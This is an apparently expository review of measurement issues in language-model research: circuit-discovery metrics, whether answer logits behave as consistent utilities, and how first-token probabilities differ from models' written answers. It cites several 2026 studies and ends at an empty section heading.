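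A circuit's apparent size may depend on how much of the output distribution it has to reproduce. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the subset of a model, at a given size, that best approximates the model's full output. A small subset, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the most likely part of the distribution.

KL divergence also shrinks small effects. When two distributions are close, the positive and negative terms in the sum nearly cancel, leaving a value roughly proportional to the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two connections are each removed from an otherwise intact network, and one shifts the logits in the same pattern as the other but a tenth as much. The weaker connection's score is about a hundredth of the stronger one's under KL divergence, but about a tenth under the logit difference.

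The cancellation also causes numerical errors. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, scored the connections of GPT-2 models with a standard circuit-discovery library. In three tests at the default precision, 19%, 46% and 59% of the scores were negative or off by more than 10%. Nearly all these errors were in tiny scores, and the library still identified the same 1,000 most important connections. At half that precision, it recovered only 38% of the top 1,000 in GPT-2 medium, while a formula that starts from the logits instead of rounded probabilities recovered 99.9%. Computers can also round a very small probability to zero, which can make the divergence infinite, as *Demystifying Variance* found with Pythia-160M.

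### Tools that explain one logit

*Layer-wise Target Propagation*, from March 2026, extends direct logit attribution to indirect effects. The method passes the output vector of the token to be explained backwards through a simplified, linear version of the network. One forward and one backward pass give every head and neuron a score for its contribution to that token's logit. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, this took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

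The two methods mostly agree on which parts matter. On 200 prompts like the one about John and Mary, they shared 14 of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the signs of their scores matched for every head with a real causal effect. The rank correlation across all 1,024 heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was largely noise.

Explaining only a token's logit can miss heads that raise its probability by lowering other tokens' logits. If "Mary" and "John" are the only options and both have a logit of 2, a head that lowers John's logit to 0 raises Mary's probability from 0.5 to 0.88. Mary's own logit stays at 2, so the head gets no direct credit for the increase.

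The researchers give this as one reason for a weak result on the same task. When they switched parts back on in order of importance, the probability of the right name climbed above 140% of its normal level, then fell as opposing parts returned. Ranking heads by the size of their activations gave a better overall score than the researchers' importance ranking, 92.9 against 86.9. Approximation errors also contributed, so the experiment can't show how much of the shortfall came from the choice of target. The researchers leave attributing probabilities to future work.

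Attribution graphs usually explain a single logit as well. To build one, researchers replace the MLPs with a model made of learned features, few of which are active at once, and trace how the features influence each other and the output. A graph for "Paris" would show a feature that means "a city comes next" as important for raising Paris's logit, even if the feature raised Rome's equally. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same kind of graph to explain the score of a linear probe that detects a concept in the residual stream, instead of a logit. The graph then shows how the network came to represent the concept, whether or not the concept affects the next word.

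Two metrics may produce different circuits even if the network performs the task in only one way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involved copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the tokens were, not the metric. The circuits had different connections, even when the search was repeated under the same conditions. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. A researcher who finds one circuit with the logit difference and another with KL divergence can similarly score each circuit with the other's metric. If both circuits score well on both metrics, their different connections are not evidence of two mechanisms.

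## Do answer logits behave like stable utilities?

Researchers use attribution and patching to find what produced a model's scores. Economists have also asked whether those scores measure what the model values. Answer logits can be utilities only if the difference between two options' logits stays the same when the options swap places or another option is added. Several studies from 2026 tested this and usually found that the ranking of the options by logit was much more stable than the sizes of the differences.

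### Reading utilities off the logits

Buchanan and Foster make the strongest claim. They argue that a language model's utilities are its logits, that researchers can record these directly, and that the only noise comes from sampling.

They gave twelve models investment choices. In one, option A has an expected return of 5% and a risk (standard deviation) of 10%, while option B has 12% and 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the next token is the answer. For seven open-weight models, they recorded the logits of the option letters. For five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly estimated the letters' probabilities from repeated answers.

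They then fitted the formula

logit = κ × (μ − βR) + a constant shared by all the options,

where μ is the expected return in per cent and R is μ² plus the square of the standard deviation. β measures aversion to risk, and κ is the scale, the number of nats per unit of utility. β was positive for every model and ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. A portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% has an R of 1,000, so its risk costs it the equivalent of about 3 percentage points of return in the least risk-averse model and 11 in the most. In the open-weight models, the formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in logit differences, after a correction for the order of the options.

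However, the fitted risk attitude can depend heavily on wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with a neutral rewording and 0.0002 with a compact layout of the same figures. The model went from one of the most risk-averse to almost ignoring risk. Gemma 4's β varied far less, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050 for all three prompts.

### Six consistency checks

Buchanan and Foster scored each model on six indices, where 1 means full consistency.

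| Index | What it checks | Range over the models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How much probability goes to the offered letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Whether two identical portfolios are equally likely | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Whether a portfolio with more return and less risk is more likely | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Whether choices from three pairs fit one ranking | 0.857–1.000 |
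| Continuity | Whether preference passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| IIA | Whether the odds stay the same when a worse third portfolio appears | 0.122–0.920 |

To test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), they added a third portfolio with less return and more risk than either of the others. If D is the resulting change in the log-odds between the original two, the index is

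2 ÷ (1 + e^|D|).

No change gives 1, and a change of 1.1 nats gives 0.5.

The contrast between perfect monotonicity and poor IIA arises partly because the monotonicity, transitivity and continuity indices depend only on which portfolio has the higher logit, while the IIA and reflexivity indices depend on the size of a difference. If A leads B by 6 nats and a third option cuts the lead to 3, the IIA index for that comparison is only 0.095, although A is still the clear favourite. For most of the proprietary models, chance variation between repeated answers also lowers the IIA index, because the formula counts a change in either direction as a violation.

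### When position decides the choice

Each menu appeared twice, with the portfolios swapped between A and B. Suppose A's logit exceeds B's by 3 when portfolio X is option A, and by 1 when portfolio Y is option A. The model favours option A both times, so it favours X in one order and Y in the other. Buchanan and Foster measure the preference for X as half the difference between the two gaps, (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 nat. The average of the gaps, 2 nats, is the bonus for being option A. Any two gaps can be split this way, so the method yields a "preference" of some size even for a model that always takes the first option.

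Offering a model the same portfolio as both options isolates the bonus. Qwen 3 14B's reflexivity index was 0.001, which means it favored one of two identical portfolios by odds of about 2,000 to 1. Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000.

This bias also appears when the portfolios differ. In their appendix, Buchanan and Foster count how often the open-weight models chose the same letter in both orders, so that position rather than content determined the choice. These cases contradict their claim that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are identical and either choice gives the same result.

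| Type of menu | Average preference after correction | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio is better on both return and risk | 6.1 nats | 0% |
| More return comes with more risk | 4.2 nats | 14% |
| The two portfolios have about equal utility | 1.8 nats | 42% |

Position therefore determines many of the choices that depend on the model's attitude to risk. The bonus also varies between sets of menus. For Qwen 3 8B, it averaged 0.30 nats in favour of A on one set and 0.97 nats in favour of B on another. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew in all four and changed direction in one.

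They also report that models with a strong position bias have the worst IIA scores, but across all twelve models the correlation between the published reflexivity and IIA indices is only 0.24. Ministral 3 scored 0.088 on reflexivity and 0.824 on IIA, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327.

### How much of the IIA failure is scale?

Gemma 4 had the lowest IIA index, 0.122, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.920. Inverting the index formula gives shifts of about 2.7 nats for Gemma and 0.16 nats for Llama, which suggests that Llama's preferences are far more stable.

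But Gemma 4's logit differences are also much larger. For the choice between a 5% and a 12% return described above, the fitted formula gives option B a lead of 7.6 nats in Gemma 4 and 0.12 nats in Llama. A shift of 2.7 nats would leave Gemma 4 firmly in favour of B, but a shift of 0.16 nats could reverse Llama's choice. Dividing each shift by κ puts the models on a common scale, on which one unit corresponds to roughly one percentage point of expected return.

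| Model | IIA index | Equivalent shift (nats) | Scale κ | Shift ÷ κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |

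By this measure Gemma 4 is the most stable of the seven models, and Llama 3.1 8B is the second least stable, after Gemma 2. The calculation is only illustrative, because converting an average index into a shift doesn't give the average shift, and the estimates of κ come from different menus. Even so, it shows that the IIA index depends on both how much a preference changes and how large the model's logit differences are to begin with. Someone who relies on the probabilities needs the shift in nats. Dividing that shift by κ expresses the irrelevant option's effect as an equivalent difference in return.

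Buchanan and Foster also varied the scale directly by training three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk attitude, with κ set to 1, 2 and 4. The IIA index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496. If the shift had only grown in proportion to κ, the last figure would have been about 0.80, so training with a larger κ also made the preferences less stable relative to their scale.

### Does observing a logit make it a utility?

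The mathematical part of Buchanan and Foster's claim is correct, but sampling from any softmax fits a random utility model, even an untrained network's. The fit therefore can't show that the logits measure what a model values.

The logit also belongs to an answer letter, so a portfolio gets the logit of "A" in one prompt and the logit of "B" in the next. The general equation that links logits to utilities lets an option's utility depend on the prompt, so it can fit any logits. It is testable only if a portfolio must have the same utility in every prompt. Buchanan and Foster accept that this requirement does not follow from the architecture, so they test it. The reflexivity and IIA results show that it fails.

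Recording logits removes the sampling error in estimates from repeated answers and reveals preferences too weak to show up in a few dozen samples. But a precise measurement from one prompt doesn't show what the logits would be for a different prompt.

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to be almost neutral to risk, using an objective built around matching its logit differences on pairs of portfolios to a chosen utility function. After training, the function explained 99.97% of the variation in those differences, yet the IIA index was only 0.355. A utility function can therefore describe a model's choices between two options almost perfectly and still fail when a third option appears. The index reached 0.948 with a different objective that also penalised changes in the odds after a third option appeared. This suggests that neither the softmax nor the network makes the instability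 unavoidable, at least for menus like those in the training data.

### One extra option in a decision model

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested IIA on questions with right answers. They studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The texts included news articles and requests to a bank, and the options were possible topics. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and made 299,463 calls to the model.

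For each text, they measured the log-odds between the correct label and the most probable wrong label, then added a third label. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical calls, so they ran every option set twice and subtracted the variation between repeats. They focused on texts where both original labels had a probability of at least 5%.

On the two main datasets, adding one label typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 nats of random variation. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, caused a shift of 0.20 to 0.23 nats. If each label had a fixed score, adding another label would not have changed these odds.

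With unrelated labels as padding, the shift grew from 0.26 nats at four options to 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. A shift of 1 nat moves a probability of 0.70 down to 0.46 or up to 0.86. The top choice was much steadier. Across all the banking texts, adding one label changed it in 5% to 6% of cases, unless the label was a paraphrase of the rival. With 255 options, accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 81.4%.

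Some dependence on the list may be reasonable, because options help clarify each other's meaning. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. Removing "not at all important", which had attracted little probability, lowered "very important" from 84% to 75% and raised "not very important" from 7% to 15%. "Not very important" was then the bottom of the scale and may have taken on a stronger meaning. But a news topic reveals little about what two banking labels mean, so this explanation doesn't work well for Jev's response to unrelated options.

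### The paraphrase test

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer is a version of the red bus and blue bus problem. The table compares Jev's probabilities with the predictions of Luce's rule and elimination by aspects. Both predictions start from an average probability of 0.656 for the right answer when there are two options.

| | Right answer | Original wrong answer | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
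| Luce's rule | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Jev | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The right answer kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase received only about a third of the wrong answers' share. Jev's log-odds of the right answer over the original wrong answer rose by 0.37 nats, between the zero predicted by Luce's rule and the 0.69 predicted by elimination by aspects, so the two wordings behaved as partial substitutes. A tool that compared only these two options would show stronger support for the right answer, even though that answer's probability had fallen slightly.

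### Why scoring options separately costs accuracy

Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two baselines. Kev-4B scores each option independently of the others, then converts the scores to probabilities. The second baseline gives Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, the full list in a prompt and measures the probability of each option's name. The accuracy figures cover only contested texts, and the long lists contain unrelated labels.

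| System | Shift from one added option | Accuracy with 2 options | Accuracy with 255 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 nats | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 nats | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 nats | 54.9% | 49.7% |

They also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label and took the label with the highest probability of "yes". Adding other labels shifted the log-ratios of these probabilities by at most about 0.02 nats, because Jev answers each question independently. But this method was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking an ordinary multiple-choice question. The gap was wider with 128 options, where the yes-or-no method was 69.3% accurate and multiple choice was 84.9% accurate. Ties between labels explain little of the gap.

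This is probably because a yes-or-no question asks whether a label fits, while a multiple-choice question asks which label fits best. A complaint about a missing bank card could fit both "late card" and "lost card". If both get a high probability of "yes", the small difference between them is a poor guide to which label is better. When the labels are presented together, a model can compare them, but this comparison also makes each label's score depend on the others.

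Separate scoring doesn't always reduce accuracy. With two options, Kev-4B was slightly more accurate than Jev, but its accuracy fell more than Jev's as the list grew. Each added label has a fixed score that may exceed the right label's, and a separate scorer can't use the other labels to correct the mistake.

Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, an open model of the same general type, and recovered its logit differences. The right label's lead over a fixed rival grew by 0.24 to 2.07 nats each time the number of options doubled. Scale affects the comparison here too. On a task of sorting support tickets by topic, the lead grew by 0.80 nats per doubling in a version they had trained further and by 0.24 in the original, but the further-trained version started with a lead of 25.9 nats and the original with 5.3. From two options to the longest list tested, the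 lead grew by 9% in the further-trained version (12 options) and 13% in the original (10 options).

Khan and colleagues also had the model choose between every pair of labels and used those choices to predict the results for full lists. Their predictions of accuracy were off by at most 4.7 percentage points, but their predictions of the right label's probability were off by 9 to 23 points on average. Pairwise choices therefore predict which option will win from a longer list much better than they predict its probability.

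### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model's choices may come from several rankings. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items on each of four questions: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They showed each pair in both orders, with four wordings, and sampled repeatedly.

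Suppose each option has one utility and the noise is independent with the same distribution for every option. A model that usually picks A over B and B over C must then pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than one noisy ranking could produce. The violations persisted with the wording and order held fixed. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

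A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. If a model follows A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B each a third of the time, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

A mixture of rankings also breaks IIA, even if each ranking obeys it. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer in one of two modes. The probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 8 : 1 : 1 in the first mode and 1 : 4 : 5 in the second.

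| | A and B on offer | A, B and C on offer |
|---|---|---|
| First mode | A 0.89, B 0.11 | A 0.80, B 0.10, C 0.10 |
| Second mode | A 0.20, B 0.80 | A 0.10, B 0.40, C 0.50 |
| Average | A 0.54, B 0.46 | A 0.45, B 0.25, C 0.30 |
| Average odds of A over B | 1.2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

Adding C leaves the odds between A and B unchanged within each mode. But it lowers their combined probability mostly in the second mode, where B gets most of its support, so the overall odds move towards A. If one softmax reproduced the average probabilities across modes, A's logit would exceed B's by 0.18 nats without C and 0.59 nats with it. Within the modes, the differences are 2.08 and −1.39 nats, so the overall logit difference does not describe the preference in either mode.

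Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each allowing for random guessing. On the car dilemmas, fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's comparisons took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, while fitting Gemma 4 31B's took only one. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

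The extra rankings don't necessarily represent competing values. In the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations, Denver was third in two and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. The mixture also can't explain every violation. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the method found a single ranking, yet the violations clearly exceeded what one noisy ranking should produce. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated between items could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred.

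### Utilities fitted to sampled choices

*Utility Engineering* estimated utilities from answers instead of logits. For most experiments, it asked the model each question ten times at temperature 1 and combined the answers from both orders of the options. It then fitted Thurstone's model with normal noise, giving each outcome its own noise level. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models, and a linear probe predicted the utilities from hidden states more accurately in larger models too. This suggests the networks hold some information about the ranking, although a probe cannot show that they use it to choose.

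The separate noise levels affect how these results compare with those of Chawla and colleagues. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 10. A then beats B 92% of the time but beats C only 58% of the time, because C's utility varies widely. This breaks the rule that Chawla and colleagues tested, even though the averages form one ranking. Their test therefore rejects a single ranking with equal noise, but not the more flexible model in *Utility Engineering*. A true cycle, like GPT-OSS 20B's choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman, would count against both models.

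*Utility Engineering* treats order effects as a sign of indifference. A model with no preference might always answer "A" when forced to choose, and averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split. As evidence, the paper reports that averaging helped the fitted utilities predict held-out choices. Buchanan and Foster's finding that position matters most when two portfolios are close in utility also fits this interpretation.

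However, averaging probabilities can also hide a preference. In the earlier example, A's logit exceeds B's by 3 when portfolio X is option A and by 1 when X is option B. Averaging the logit differences gives a preference of 1 nat for X. X's probabilities in the two orders are 0.953 and 0.269, which average 0.611, equivalent to a preference of only 0.45 nats. If the bonus for option A were 7 nats instead of 2, averaging the logit differences would still give 1 nat, but X's average probability would be 0.501, and ten samples in each order would almost certainly all be "A". The model's behavior would then be close to indifferent between the portfolios and very sensitive to their position, but the 1-nat difference would still be real information about how the network evaluates them, which sampling would miss.

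The robustness tests in *Utility Engineering* have a similar limit. The paper reports high correlations between utilities fitted with different languages, wordings and answer labels in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A correlation stays the same if every utility in one set doubles, so it can confirm that outcomes keep their relative positions but not that preferences keep their strength. The prompts also offered only two outcomes at a time, so they could not show whether adding a third would change the odds between the first two.

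Sampled choices recover clear rankings well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities in much the same way and checked whether models assigned more utility to saving more members of the same religion, species or country. The average rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility was 0.9998. These comparisons are easy, like those with portfolios that were better on both return and risk.

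One of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This result relies on harder comparisons across groups. To calculate such rates, the study fitted a curve of utility against the number of lives for each country and found the numbers at which two curves had equal utility. Multiplying all the utilities by a constant would not change the rate, so it avoids the scale problem in the IIA index. But the rate depends on where the model becomes indifferent, and an option's position influences choices most when the model is nearly indifferent.

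## Do answer probabilities match what the model writes?

Buchanan and Foster measure most of their models' preferences using the logits of the option letters at the first position of the answer. Users read the whole answer, which may open with "Sure", a refusal or a long stretch of reasoning, so the most probable letter at the first position is not always the option the model ends up choosing.

### From the first token to the finished answer

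Suppose a prompt offers options A and B, and the first token of the answer has these probabilities:

| First token | Probability | What the model goes on to choose |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.04 | A |
| "B" | 0.06 | B |
| "Sure" | 0.50 | A 80% of the time, B 20% |
| "I" | 0.40 | Neither, because it refuses |

First-token evaluation compares only the option letters. It puts B ahead, with a probability of 0.6 once the two letters' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Finding out how often the model really chooses A means following every opening:

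P(A) = Σ P(opening) × P(A | opening) = 0.04 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.44.

The same sum gives 0.16 for B, and the model refuses the other 40% of the time. It therefore picks A almost three times as often as B in its written answers. The letters had only a tenth of the total probability, which was no longer visible after rescaling.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) measured how often the option favored by a model's first-token probabilities differs from the one it chooses in its written answer. The study gave 414 survey questions on public issues to six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, showing each question with its options in ten different orders, and trained a classifier to identify the choice in the written answer. The mismatch rate was 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but not all of it. When the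 prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token probabilities favored C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

On exam questions, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first token. For Mixtral, whose written answers and first tokens disagreed on only 9% of questions, the scores were 66.3% and 65.9%. In five of the six models, written answers to the survey also changed less than first-token answers when the options were reordered. Refusals may explain part of this, since a model that always refuses gives the same response whatever the order. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less under other changes to the prompt, except in a model whose first tokens already matched its written answers.

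These results seem to conflict with Hu and Levy's (2023) argument that prompting a model is no substitute for measuring its probabilities. The reason, as *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, is that direct measurements can reveal knowledge that a model's answers to questions about language miss. For example, one can ask a model whether "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is acceptable, or measure how probable "carry malaria" is after "Mosquitoes". But the probability of a letter after a multiple-choice question is a different kind of measurement. It still depends on how the model responds to being asked, so it can have the weaknesses of both methods.

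### Tests on newer models

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on choosing the moral of a fable from five options, and found almost no difference between two ways of scoring the choice. On 100 fables at temperature 1, Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% by the first token it generated and 71.0% by the most probable letter. GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%. Both scores come from the same position in the answer, so they show that sampling one token is about as accurate as taking the most probable one, but not whether a longer answer would have led to the same choice.

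*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses. The study listed the options in both orders, as letters and as full text, and measured how well the answers agreed across these versions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table gives the results for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

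| How the answer was obtained | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.27 |
| Probabilities after the words "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First token, with everything but the options blocked | 0.53 |
| A written choice in a fixed format | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the same model then classified | 0.76 |

When a model writes its choice in a fixed format, the choice also comes from token probabilities, with invalid options blocked. Unlike in first-token evaluation, the model reaches the choice after a familiar opening. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that such formats resemble the tasks models see in instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. Much of the trouble with first-token evaluation may therefore come from measuring the probabilities at the start of the response.

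### Reasoning before the answer

In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) studied a shortcut that makes this problem worse, in which an evaluator adds "Let me think step by step" to a question but reads the probabilities of the answer letters before the model has written any reasoning. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, this lowered accuracy on school science questions from 80.76% to 45.48%. When Li and colleagues shuffled the options, the model gave the first letter the highest probability 93.54% of the time. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 75.24%.

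The information was still in the network. A linear probe trained on the hidden state at the same position reached 78.94%. On questions with pictures, the added sentence cut the letters' combined probability about fourteen-fold, to 1.5 in a billion. Such a tiny total is a warning sign, but it doesn't show by itself that the ranking is wrong. Without the sentence, the total was only about 2 in 100 million, and the ranking was still right 83% of the time. The sentence also changed the letters' probabilities relative to each other, so rescaling couldn't repair the result. The effect varied across models and benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only 3 points, and the Qwen model gained 6 on another benchmark.

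When a model reasons before answering, its first token may be almost useless for predicting the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on maths problems. Forcing it to start with its twentieth most likely token, which had a probability of about 3 in 10 million, barely changed how often it solved the problem. In the version without instruction tuning, the same change lowered the success rate from 70% to 55%.

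Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities of reasoning models at the first token after the reasoning. This solves the problem of position but changes what the number means. Suppose a model reasons its way to A in 70% of runs and to B in 30%, and then gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. Any single reading is close to certainty, for A or for B. The model's overall probability of answering A is

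0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696,

and estimating it requires many separate runs. The reading after one run measures how firmly the answer follows from that piece of reasoning.

Researchers can also interrupt the reasoning to see what the model would answer if it had to stop there. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forces an answer after each step and records the most probable option, which shows when the leading option last changed. In two Qwen 3 models, Ahnert and colleagues found that more reasoning did not consistently improve how well simulated opinions matched survey data, and sometimes made the match worse.

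### Several wordings for one answer

Suppose a model answers "No" with probability 0.40, "Yes" with 0.35 and "Yeah" with 0.25. "No" is the most probable answer, although the model writes "Yes" or "Yeah" 60% of the time. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and illustrated it with "computer" and "PC". Wordings with the same meaning split a fixed amount of probability, so each can be less probable than another answer's only wording, even when their total is higher.

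To compare answers by meaning, one has to add up the probabilities of their wordings. In terms of logits,

P(agree) = (e^z_Yes + e^z_Yeah) ÷ Σ e^z_s,

so a single option with the same probability would have the logit

z_agree = ln(e^z_Yes + e^z_Yeah).

The logit of "Yes" is 0.13 below that of "No", but the pooled logit is 0.41 above that of "No", which matches odds of 0.60 to 0.40. Adding the two logits instead of pooling them would break shift invariance, because their sum would rise by 10 if every logit rose by 5.

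What the model writes still depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always produces "No", because it picks the most probable individual token. With sampling, the probability of agreement is 0.60 at temperature 1, 0.54 at 0.5 and 0.46 at 0.3. Lowering the temperature can reverse the majority answer because it shifts probability towards the most probable single wording, even if another answer's wordings have a higher combined probability.

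Researchers commonly pool, or add up, the probabilities of an answer's obvious variants. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) pools "red" and "Red", with and without a space in front. Ahnert and colleagues pool tokens such as "donald" and "Tru" for a vote for Donald Trump. Pooling fragments requires care because "Don" could begin "Donald" or "Don't know". The pooled wordings must also exclude each other. The probability that an answer starts with "Yes" already includes the probability of "Yes, definitely", so adding both would count some answers twice.

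Nobody can list every wording of an answer, but *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the missing wordings cannot change the top answer if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two listed options. If those options have 0.50 and 0.30 and everything unlisted has 0.15, adding all of the unlisted probability to the second option would raise it only to 0.45. If "No" has 0.40 and "Yes" has 0.35, the missing 0.25 could put "Yes" ahead.

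Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different correction, which divides each option's probability by what it was before the question. Suppose a question raises "whirlpool bath" from 0.001 to 0.01 and "puddle" from 0.02 to 0.03. The correction ranks "whirlpool bath" first because its probability grew tenfold. This can be a good way to find the answer that the question supports, but the model would still write "puddle" three times as often.

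### Longer answers

Each token added to an answer lowers its summed log-probability or leaves it unchanged, so many researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens. The two scores can rank answers differently:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Probability of the whole | Summed log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| "Not under any circumstances" | 0.20, 0.60, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.28 | −0.57 |

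The sum is higher for "No", which the model is three times as likely to write as the longer answer. The longer answer has the higher average because its last words are easy to predict once it has begun. A fifth token with probability 0.99 would raise that average further, to −0.46, while making the whole answer slightly less likely. Summed scores therefore favour short answers, whereas per-token scores favour long, formulaic ones.

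The per-token average also depends on how the vocabulary splits words. The formula above can pool different wordings only if their scores are summed, because the average isn't the log-probability of any event. Each sum must include the marker that ends the answer. Otherwise, the score for "No" also covers "No, but" and everything else that starts the same way.

Dividing by length doesn't guarantee a better measure. When Li and colleagues scored each option's full text per token instead of scoring its letter, accuracy on the plain science questions fell from 80.76% to 52.32%. Abassy and colleagues compared several scores with people's ratings of general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs". In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the ratings the models wrote correlated with people's at 0.51 to 0.84. The per-token log-probability of the property, such as "lay eggs" after "Ducks", correlated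 at only 0.39 to 0.46, and a sentence score corrected for length and word frequency at 0.29 to 0.43. The statements share few words, so their probabilities probably also reflect how common those words are and how often people write such sentences. A measurement like Hu and Levy's is more reliable when the sentences differ only in the point of interest.

### Written and expected ratings

A model that rates something on a scale gives every possible rating some probability. Its expected rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Abassy and colleagues compared the expected rating with the rating the model wrote at temperature 0. They used 582 statements and asked seven questions about each, such as how acceptable the statement is and how common the property is.

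Nearly all the probability fell on valid ratings, so refusals and preambles did not affect the results. Ratings based on the probabilities correlated with the written ratings at 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and question. The written rating was the most probable one in 95% to 99% of cases for Qwen3-8B, but in as few as 58% for OLMo-3-7B.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable number because it picks the most likely token at each step. Suppose a model writes two-digit numbers one digit at a time, and the first digit is 7 with probability 0.5 or 9 with probability 0.4. After 7, the most likely next digit is 5, with probability 0.4, and after 9 it is 0, with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding writes 75, which has a probability of 0.20, although 90 has a probability of 0.36. Small differences in how the prompts were split into tokens also contributed to the mismatch, so Abassy and colleagues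 treat it as an upper limit on any real gap between a model's written answers and its probabilities.

Even without such effects, the written rating and the expected rating measure different things. If a model gives +2 a probability of 0.51 and −2 a probability of 0.49, it writes +2, but its expected rating is 0.04. A reader who sees only the +2 can't tell that −2 was almost as likely, and 0.04 suggests a rating near zero, which the model almost never gives. The choice can matter little in practice. Abassy and colleagues used each kind of rating to find directions in the hidden states that shift a model's judgement, and the effects of the two versions correlated at 0.993 or more.

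### Asking for percentages

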